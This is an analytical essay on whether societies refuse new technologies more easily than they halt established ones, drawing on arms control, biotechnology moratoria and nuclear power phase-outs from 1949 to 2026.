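In 1949, nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, no factory made one, and no military unit had trained with one. If timing mattered most, the United States would have been in a good position to refuse the weapon then.

That October, a few weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the new weapon. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. All eight members present advised against it. Six thought the country should never build such a bomb. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to proceed. They argued that if a country broke the pledge and tested a bomb, others could probably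 detect the test without inspectors, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

Their proposal had much of what made later refusals succeed, including a clear line, a way to check compliance and an existing substitute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress opposed it. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue after his advisers told him that the Russians could build the bomb. The United States set off its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb three years later.

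Nobody can say whether Stalin would have kept a pledge. But the decision took about three months, and the fear that a rival would have the bomb first was enough to overcome the refusal, even though the bomb had no established industry behind it.

### Destroying what armies already had

Bans on existing weapons can also work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect and 11 years after its final extended deadline.

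These weapons had military value. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, the threat of gas alone makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. Most governments decided that this advantage didn't outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation in kind. They had also had a long time to get used to fighting without gas, because a 1925 protocol had already banned its use in war, and the major powers mostly kept to it against each other in the Second World War. Syria's government, which didn't have to fear retaliation in kind from the people it was attacking, used gas anyway.

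The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that governments may agree to a ban easily and still not comply with it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From 1973 it did so largely through Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Part of the reason governments agreed so easily is that the ban was easy to break. The convention has no inspectors, and a country that suspects a violation can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

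The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 removed existing weapons much faster, with inspectors watching. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Some were nearly new, since American deployment in Europe had begun only in 1983. It helped that only two governments had to agree, and that both could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

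The treaty lasted 32 years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia had tested a missile that violated it, and both countries had complained that it left China free to build missiles they could not. Neither country had lost the ability to build the missiles, and their reasons for wanting them came back. The earlier argument about adaptation implies that removing a weapon should become less likely to be reversed as its owners move on, which did not happen here.

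Japan's removal of guns is the longest removal of an existing weapon on record, and Japan did it alone. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in 1603, its government moved the gunsmiths to one city, ordered almost no guns and, from 1609, paid the gunsmiths a salary whether they made guns or not. Scharre and Lamberth count this as about 250 years of successful restraint. The salaries provided the compensation that economists say owners need before they'll give something up, and Japan had no rival. When American warships arrived in 1853 with 64-pound guns, Japan's coastal cannons were more than two centuries old, and the Tokugawa government fell 14 years later.

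#### The landmine convention

Antipersonnel landmines had the most visible victims of any weapon discussed here. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, killing thousands of civilians. A 1980 CCW protocol regulated them, but many armies ignored its rules on marking minefields. Any one country could block a ban within the CCW, so a coalition of campaign groups worked with sympathetic governments outside it. In 1997, six years after the campaign began, 122 states signed a convention banning the mines outright.

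States have since destroyed more than 53 million stored mines. The convention also made concessions, such as permitting anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many of the countries that did join were giving up weapons they weren't using.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five countries that border Russia reconsidered their position on mines and left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. Finland left even though it had destroyed about a million mines after joining and its army had already adapted to doing without them.

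### Freezing the list of owners

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of existing owners. It let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while every other member agreed not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored this freeze on ownership. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today.

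As predicted, countries that already had the bomb supported a freeze that protected their position. But under the same treaty the other members agreed not to get one, including some, such as Sweden, that had seriously considered it and so gave up something useful before they had it. Many of these countries had an American or Soviet promise of protection as a partial substitute, and a bomb is hard to build. The treaty's success therefore doesn't show that an early promise would hold for a weapon that is easier to build, among countries without such protection.

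### Autonomous weapons after the November 2026 conference

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have long described it as a pre-emptive ban. By 2026 that was only partly true. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that a broad definition would cover many weapons already in service, including missiles that home in on radar, defences that automatically shoot down incoming fire, and many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Banning all of these would require governments to give up existing weapons. A ban limited to more advanced systems would be closer to forgoing new ones, but governments would first have to agree which systems count as more advanced.

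Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of that year for launching treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed starting them. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States.

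The talks on autonomous weapons were in their fourteenth year. Activists say that armed drones able to choose their own targets have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. If early timing were the main advantage, the campaign for a ban should have done best at the start, when fewer such weapons existed. It won no treaty then either, and Crootof pointed out as early as 2015 that the states developing these weapons had no interest in a ban.

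### Timing or usefulness?

A weapon's usefulness explains more of this record, provided usefulness means how much the weapon adds beyond the alternatives that stay legal. The third column below is a judgement of how much each weapon adds.

| Weapon and date of proposed ban | In service? | Added value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | No | High | No ban |
| MIRVs, 1969–70 | No, but in testing | High | No ban |
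| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | No | Very low | Ban has held |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Barely | Low or unknown | Ban has held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Low | Ban has held |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | Moderate | Removed by 1991, ban ended in 2019 |
| MIRVs on land, 1993 | Yes | Higher for Russia | Signed, never in force |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Low for most states | Declared stocks destroyed by 2023 |
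| Landmines, 1997 | Yes | Low, then high near Russia | Five states left in 2025–26 |

None of the five weapons in the table's first rows was an established part of any arsenal, yet governments gave up only the three with little military value. Landmines are a cleaner test of whether military value matters, because the weapon and the treaty stayed the same while the threat changed. The countries that left the treaty were those for which mines had become more valuable.

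This argument could be circular, since people may call a weapon useless because they have agreed to ban it. The exceptions that governments demanded during negotiations are better evidence, because they show what each government valued at the time. The United States kept its seabed sensors, and armies kept their dazzlers. Australia made sure the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets, did not cover an artillery shell it owned.

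Timing still affects how difficult a ban is. Banning blinding lasers required no destruction plants, whereas the last chemical weapons stocks took decades to burn or neutralise. Early limits can also be easier to verify, as the MIRV flight tests showed. Scharre and Lamberth add that a new weapon has fewer advocates inside the armed forces, but that governments may refuse to give up something whose value they don't yet know. With the hydrogen bomb, that reluctance outweighed the effect of having fewer advocates.

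Much of a weapon's usefulness depends on what a rival has or might build. Truman asked about the Russians, and Japan could neglect its guns as long as no stronger navy came. We may therefore underestimate how easily a society can refuse a useful technology if we judge by arms control, since a neighbour's adoption of other technologies may pose no threat.

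## Has biology refused techniques more easily than it has halted them?

Fear of rivals strongly influenced arms control, but it should matter less in biology, because a country that declines to edit embryos or plant modified maize is no easier to invade. Biology also has the closest historical match to forgoing acceleration. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to hold off on some uses of a new tool that was about to speed up much of their other research.

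### Gene splicing

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. For example, they can splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene every time it divides, producing enough copies to study by the next day. Isolating a single gene was a major achievement in 1969 but routine by 1995. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the recombinant DNA technique dominated research in biology.

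Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, probably gave up the most. In 1971 she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor telephoned Berg to object. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not go on, and he suspended the work that winter. By June 1972 she had made molecules that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she sterilised them in an autoclave. The following year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and Mertz's fellow student John Morrow cloned genes that seemed safer, using a joining method she had helped to discover.

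The success of Morrow and colleagues showed that almost any DNA could go into bacteria. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They asked scientists only to think carefully before splicing in other animal genes, so work like Morrow's could continue. They admitted that the danger was only potential and that their request would postpone or perhaps end some worthwhile research. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for the request since physicists had tried to keep nuclear research from Germany.

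Berg and Singer report that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although nobody could enforce it. Most were refusing a technique, since they put off experiments they had not begun, but for a few it meant halting work already under way. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments of the first type that he was already running.

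The pause lasted seven months and ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the strict categories that one panel proposed. On the third evening, lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident. The next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, though a few experiments stayed off limits. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

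The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and acknowledged that they were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations (NIH, 1976). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and showers at P4. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, but it had no such power over private companies.

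Congress tried to go further. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) describes bills from 1977 and 1978 that ranged from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. The difference from 1974 fits the idea that refusing a technique is easier than halting it, because by 1977 many more laboratories were using the technique and had research to lose. But a law is also harder to get than a promise among colleagues, and Congress could leave the problem to the NIH, whose guidelines were already in force. Even the guidelines took a lot of work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half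 of his working hours between 1976 and 1978.

The NIH began relaxing the rules in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted most of that work. No accident had harmed anyone, and tests had shown that K-12 was very unlikely to become dangerous. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to loosen them but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

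The prospect of profit had started to strain scientists' restraint well before that. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, although both men had signed the letter. The pause didn't hinder them because they had already done the experiments they needed. The 1976 guidelines did hinder the several groups racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi describes how, in early 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, the researchers kept working with the resulting clones for a time, then eventually destroyed them. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the strictest rules by building an insulin gene chemically, since the guidelines mainly addressed the risk that natural DNA might carry something unknown.

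The case has two weaknesses as a model for forgoing acceleration. First, the scientists feared that microbes would escape from laboratories, and nobody asked them to forgo gene splicing because it would make biology move too fast. Second, they kept most of the technique that was speeding biology up. A molecular biologist who obeyed the letter could still clone frog genes in the autumn of 1974, and could expect an answer about the deferred experiments within a year.

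### Edited embryos

*Heritable genome editing* changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the person who develops from it can pass the change on to their children. Many governments refused it long before anyone could do it well. A Council of Europe convention prohibited it in 1997, about 15 years before scientists developed CRISPR, the tool that made precise editing cheap. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

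The American refusal began with the same committee that had overseen gene splicing. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts how, as that controversy faded in the early 1980s, the committee began reviewing experiments that put genes into people. It soon made clear that it would not consider heritable changes. Since December 2015, a clause in Congress's annual spending laws has also stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a modified embryo. Nobody may run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the clause works as a ban. Congress never had to vote separately on outlawing the technique, which is the advantage that prior approval should give to refusal.

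The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation, a treatment some families want. The treatment replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, which carry a little DNA of their own, with a donor's. Britain legalised it in 2015, and doctors there announced in July 2025 that eight healthy babies had been born through it.

The best-known breach came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited two embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because there are much simpler ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It had to convict him of practising medicine illegally, because China had only ministry guidelines against what he did. China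 has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

Most people have lost little from the refusal to edit embryos because, as with blinding lasers, a close substitute already exists. A couple who risk passing on a serious disease can usually have several embryos tested and implant one without the faulty gene, so editing would help only the few who can't produce a healthy embryo.

A small industry is forming. Undark (2026) named three start-ups hoping to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Two of the start-ups have since closed. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that opposes heritable editing, attributes the closures to money trouble and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan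 Genomics, went on to start Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported in September that the company was testing its methods on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Companies can also move abroad. A reporter told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Preventive was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Bootstrap Bio had considered Honduras, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Laboratories are still developing the technique, and research on embryos is legal in many countries. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described an experiment in June that edited human embryos at the single-cell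 stage. The refusal has held for decades, but there has been very little demand for the technique. If editing becomes safe and a few clinics abroad start to offer it, legislators will face parents who can point to healthy children.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a living mirror cell, and experts thought in 2024 that doing so would take at least another decade.

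In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. The group asked funders to reject any project that aimed to create one, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped after studying the risks.

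The early response came mostly from scientists and advisory bodies. In February 2025, participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed the warning. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium later that year, but neither statement binds governments or laboratories.

This is the easiest kind of refusal, because no company sells mirror bacteria and hardly any scientist has built a career on them. Refusal becomes harder as it gets closer to the work chemists already do. Mirror proteins make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. To make long ones cheaply, some chemists want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome is not alive, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Stopping short of the mirror ribosome would be safer, but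 it would deny a valuable tool to the people already trying to build it.

### Halting virus experiments

The kind of *gain-of-function* research that worries people most makes a virus more harmful or better at spreading, usually to learn which changes in nature would be dangerous. In 2011, two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. In response to the outcry, the leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

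The US government then halted some of the work itself. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous in this way, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The decision followed a summer of accidents in government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, though nobody fell ill.

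Francis Collins, who then ran the NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and the agency had granted exceptions to ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS researchers, for instance, argued that they needed a virus adapted to mice to test vaccines. The pause ended in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. Within about a year, reviewers had approved new work by both of the laboratories behind the ferret experiments.

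President Trump ordered a second halt on 5 May 2025, a day before another set of review rules was due to take effect. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. By that summer the NIH had told dozens of researchers to stop, including some who worked on tuberculosis, a disease few people had associated with the controversy. Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline in September.

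Researchers resisted these halts, as economists would expect, but twice a president's administration stopped established work without a vote in Congress and without compensating anyone. It could do so because the government was funding the research and only had to stop sending money, whereas ending private work requires passing or enforcing a law. The accidents of 2014 and the suspicion in 2025 that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory also made the halts easier. The difficulty of halting work already under way is visible mainly in the exemptions. Almost half of the projects stopped in 2014 received one, whereas nobody needed one from the 1974 moratorium.

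### Modified crops

The American guidelines of 1976 prohibited the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms into the environment, as the NIH explained that autumn, so at first nobody could plant a modified crop in a field. Regulators gradually lifted that ban during the 1980s. American farmers began planting modified soya, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996, and by 2000 modified varieties covered more than half of the country's soya and cotton fields.

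Europe also approved several modified crops, then stopped. In June 1999, five governments led by France and Denmark announced that they would block further approvals. New crops needed prior approval, so the governments could do this without passing a law. The stoppage lasted until 2004. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, became established, mostly in Spain. When the European Union (EU) let its members ban cultivation on their own territory in 2015, more than half of them did.

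Timing is only part of the explanation. Europeans had just been through the mad cow crisis, during which officials assured them that beef was safe, and many no longer trusted regulators. British supermarkets also withdrew a product that people were already buying. They had sold a purée made from modified tomatoes since 1996, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and withdrew it in 1999 as public opinion turned. Shoppers could buy ordinary purée from the same shelf instead.

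The European stoppage was, strictly speaking, a freeze that left existing approvals in place, and those approvals mattered most for animal feed. Livestock farmers relied on imported soya, much of it genetically modified, and they kept importing tens of millions of tonnes a year while their governments refused to let anyone grow the modified crop.

In the United States, opponents of genetically modified food struggled even to get it labelled. In 2012, California voters rejected mandatory labels by 51% to 49%, after food and seed companies outspent the measure's supporters by about five to one. But Americans did refuse modified wheat before anyone was growing it commercially. Monsanto had developed a wheat that tolerated the same weedkiller as its successful soya. Many wheat farmers feared that customers in Japan and Europe would stop buying American wheat, and the company shelved the project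 in 2004. Because the company, country and modified trait were the same for both crops, comparing them isolates the effect of timing better than comparing continents does. The comparison is still imperfect, because most wheat is eaten by people and most soya is fed to animals.

Two county votes allow a similar comparison. Mendocino County in California banned genetically modified crops in 2004, when hardly anyone there grew them, and the ban took effect without much trouble. Jackson County in Oregon passed a ban by a large majority in 2014, but some of its farmers had already planted modified alfalfa, which lives for several years. Two of them sued, asking for $4.2 million in compensation if they had to destroy it. The ban survived, but to settle the case the county let growers keep their existing alfalfa for up to eight years.

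Europe's refusal has begun to weaken for gene editing, a newer technique that looks more like ordinary breeding. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for modified crops covered gene-edited plants too. Plant breeders and many scientists complained that Europe was falling behind countries with looser rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat plants with a limited number of such edits much like conventional ones. The strict rules would still apply to other gene-edited plants, including any edited to tolerate weedkillers, and to the older modified crops that provoked the refusal.

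### Who had something to lose?

Perhaps timing matters only because few careers and profits depend on a technique when it is new. If that is right, scientists would give up an old technique as readily as a new one, provided nobody made a living from it.

The gene-splicing case partly supports this. In 1975, the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted that the new methods had no practical application yet, and compliance was excellent. Two years later, when a company had been founded and laboratories were racing for the insulin gene, one laboratory broke the rules. But careers were at stake from the start. Mertz gave up a chance at one of the decade's great discoveries, and Berg lost the lead in a field he had helped to create. Flu researchers paused in 2012 although the disputed experiments were central to their work. Both groups expected to resume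 soon, which probably explains their restraint better than a lack of ambition does, since scientists can accept losing a few months if everyone else loses them too.

Some of those who refuse a technique also have an interest in refusing it. The gene-therapy organisations that want a moratorium on edited babies represent people who develop treatments for patients already born. A scandal over a child harmed by editing could set their field back years, so giving up heritable editing protects their work.

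Crops are the hardest case for this explanation. Some of the world's largest chemical and seed companies, several of them European, had spent heavily on modified plants and wanted to sell them in Europe. They failed because the decision was up to governments, whose voters saw little benefit in cheaper weed control. Governments let livestock farmers, who did depend on modified soya, keep using it.

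## Are energy and transport technologies easier to keep out than to close down?

On 27 November 2016, 54.2% of Swiss voters rejected a Green Party initiative to shut each of the country's nuclear reactors after 45 years. Less than six months later, on 21 May 2017, 58.2% approved an energy law under which the government would license no new reactors but would let the existing five run for as long as inspectors considered them safe, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss voters approve gradual nuclear phase out*.

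The 2016 initiative would also have banned new reactors, so its closing dates set it apart. The Swiss government's *Popular Initiative “For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme”* lists three closures in 2017, a fourth in 2024 and the last in 2029. Together the five reactors produced around 40% of the country's electricity. The initiative also needed a majority of the 26 cantons, and only six supported it, according to DW's *Swiss reject quick nuclear exit* (2016).

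Most No voters shared the Greens' goal. Lutz and Lebert (2017), in *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016*, found that 76% of voters wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power, including 63% of those who had voted No. No voters disliked the timetable, which 82% of them called unrealistic. Many also feared shortages or more imports, but only 15% mentioned costs or jobs.

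The power companies had emphasized costs. 1815.ch's *Axpo will 4,1 Milliarden Franken bei frühzeitigem Atomausstieg* reported that Axpo, which ran two of the four plants, would demand 4.1 billion francs in compensation. The government expected claims in the hundreds of millions per plant. In *Nuclear power phase-out will cost billions* (2016), Alpiq, another owner, put its loss at about 2.5 billion francs but conceded that its reactors' electricity cost more to produce than its market price. Campaigners replied that the owners of loss-making plants had nothing to lose. Axpo answered that it had invested for 60 years of operation and expected prices to recover, so much of what it was defending was income it had not yet earned.

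In 2017 the debate shifted to household bills. The energy minister, Doris Leuthard, put the cost of supporting renewables at 40 francs a year for an average family, according to Quartz's *Switzerland has voted to phase out nuclear power*. The Swiss People's Party warned of 3,200 francs for a household of four, The Independent reported. *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 21. Mai 2017* (Tresch, Lebert and colleagues, 2017) found that 36% of No voters cited high costs or more expensive electricity. The freeze passed even though its opponents worried more about money than opponents of early closure had.

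The two ballots also differed in other ways. The Swiss government's *Energy Act (EnA)* describes a package that also promoted renewable energy, cut consumption and supported large hydropower plants. The government and parliament had opposed the initiative but backed the law. The business federation economiesuisse opposed the initiative and stayed neutral on the law. Support among followers of the centre-right FDP rose from 18% for the initiative to 47% for the law. Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont (2017), in *Das Ja zum Energiegesetz*, argue that voters judge energy proposals mainly as whole packages. If so, the 58.2% vote for the law was only partly a vote on reactors.

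Comparing older Swiss votes removes some of these differences. Protesters ended plans for two plants in the 1980s, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss nuclear plants to remain on grid*. In 1990 and again in 2003, voters decided on a milder and a stricter nuclear initiative on the same day, and the government opposed both.

| Year | Milder proposal | Yes | Stricter proposal | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
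| 1990 | Build no reactors for ten years | 54.5% | Close the existing ones as well | 47.1% |
| 2003 | Extend the building ban and make it harder to run old reactors | 41.6% | Close all reactors in stages | 33.7% |
| 2016–17 | License no new reactors, within a wider energy law | 58.2% | Close each reactor after 45 years | 45.8% |

The milder proposal was almost bound to do better, since hardly anyone wants to close old reactors and build new ones. Its lead was 7 or 8 percentage points when both questions were on the same ballot and 12 points in 2016–17, so perhaps a third of the later gap arose because the milder proposal was part of a package with official backing. Even 12 points is less than the 17 that students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment gave an option for being the status quo. An advantage of this size decides the vote when opinion is evenly divided, as in 1990, but it was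 not enough to save the milder proposal in 2003.

The 2017 law also meant giving up very little. Three groups of companies had applied in 2008 to build new reactors, but they shelved the plans after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and, with electricity prices low, had no reason to revive them.

Even so, the ban may not survive its first ten years. News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reported in June that parliament had voted to lift it, as a counter-proposal to a popular initiative against blackouts. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and handed in more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* reports that the vote will be on 28 February 2027. In a 2024 poll, 53% favoured lifting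 the ban.

The power companies Axpo, Alpiq and BKW are campaigning for a Yes, although their alliance stresses that lifting the ban wouldn't mean anyone will build a reactor. The opponents' campaign page, Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), quotes BKW's head of production as calling new reactors unrealistic under today's conditions, with costs near the top of estimates that range from 10 to 40 billion francs. The companies apparently want the option even if they have no plans to use it.

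### Closing reactors in the rest of Europe

Austria rejected nuclear power after building a reactor but before starting it. By 1978 the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, was finished at a cost of more than 5 billion schillings, and the fuel was on site. In a referendum on 5 November, 50.5% of voters opposed starting it up, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably led some people to vote No because they opposed him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

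The owners kept Zwentendorf in working order until 1985 in case Austrians changed their minds. They had lost billions, but they were publicly owned utilities, and no household or factory had ever used the plant's electricity. This suggests that having users protects a technology better than the money already spent on it. But if one voter in 200 had switched sides, the plant could have opened without ever having had users, and it would be an example of the opposite.

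Germany took 23 years to close all 19 of its working reactors. In June 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities how much more electricity each reactor could generate, which gave the reactors a total life of about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by an average of 12 years in 2010. After Fukushima it abandoned the extension, closed eight reactors and set final dates for the other nine. The Bundestag approved the new timetable by 513 votes to 79. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures by a few months, to 15 April 2023.

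The government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. The cost to everyone else was probably larger. In 2022 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima had cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. An earlier version of their study gave about $12 billion, and the figure depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Voters had watched Fukushima on television but could not tell which deaths the extra coal smoke had caused, so the harm they could see was a reason to close the reactors.

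Sweden decided on a phase-out in 1980, when it had six reactors running and six more finished or under construction. A referendum that March offered voters three versions of a phase-out and no option to keep nuclear power permanently. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date but let the utilities bring all twelve reactors into operation. The government closed two, in 1999 and 2005, and compensated the owner. In June 2010, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies build replacements for the remaining ten. Owners closed four of the ten between 2015 and 2020 because the reactors were losing money.

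Belgium passed a law in 2003 that barred new nuclear reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation, which would have closed the last in 2025. As the closure dates approached, governments postponed several of them. On 15 May 2025, parliament repealed the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Some reactors had closed by then, but the repeal also lifted the ban on new ones, so the ban lasted no longer than the plan to close existing reactors.

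A distant deadline makes a phase-out easier to pass because the legislators who vote for it won't have to find the replacement electricity themselves. It also gives later legislators decades to change their minds. Germany nearly reversed its phase-out too. In 2010 the government announced that it would let reactors run longer, and the reversal might have lasted if the Fukushima accident had not happened six months later.

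### How the United States stopped building reactors

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Although no federal law ever banned new reactors, nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to new technologies.

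A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and regulators could order changes in between. They ordered many after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Builders had to tear out finished work and redo it while the utility paid interest on a plant that earned nothing. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12%, a plausible rate for the early 1980s, owed another $120 million for each year of delay. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors.

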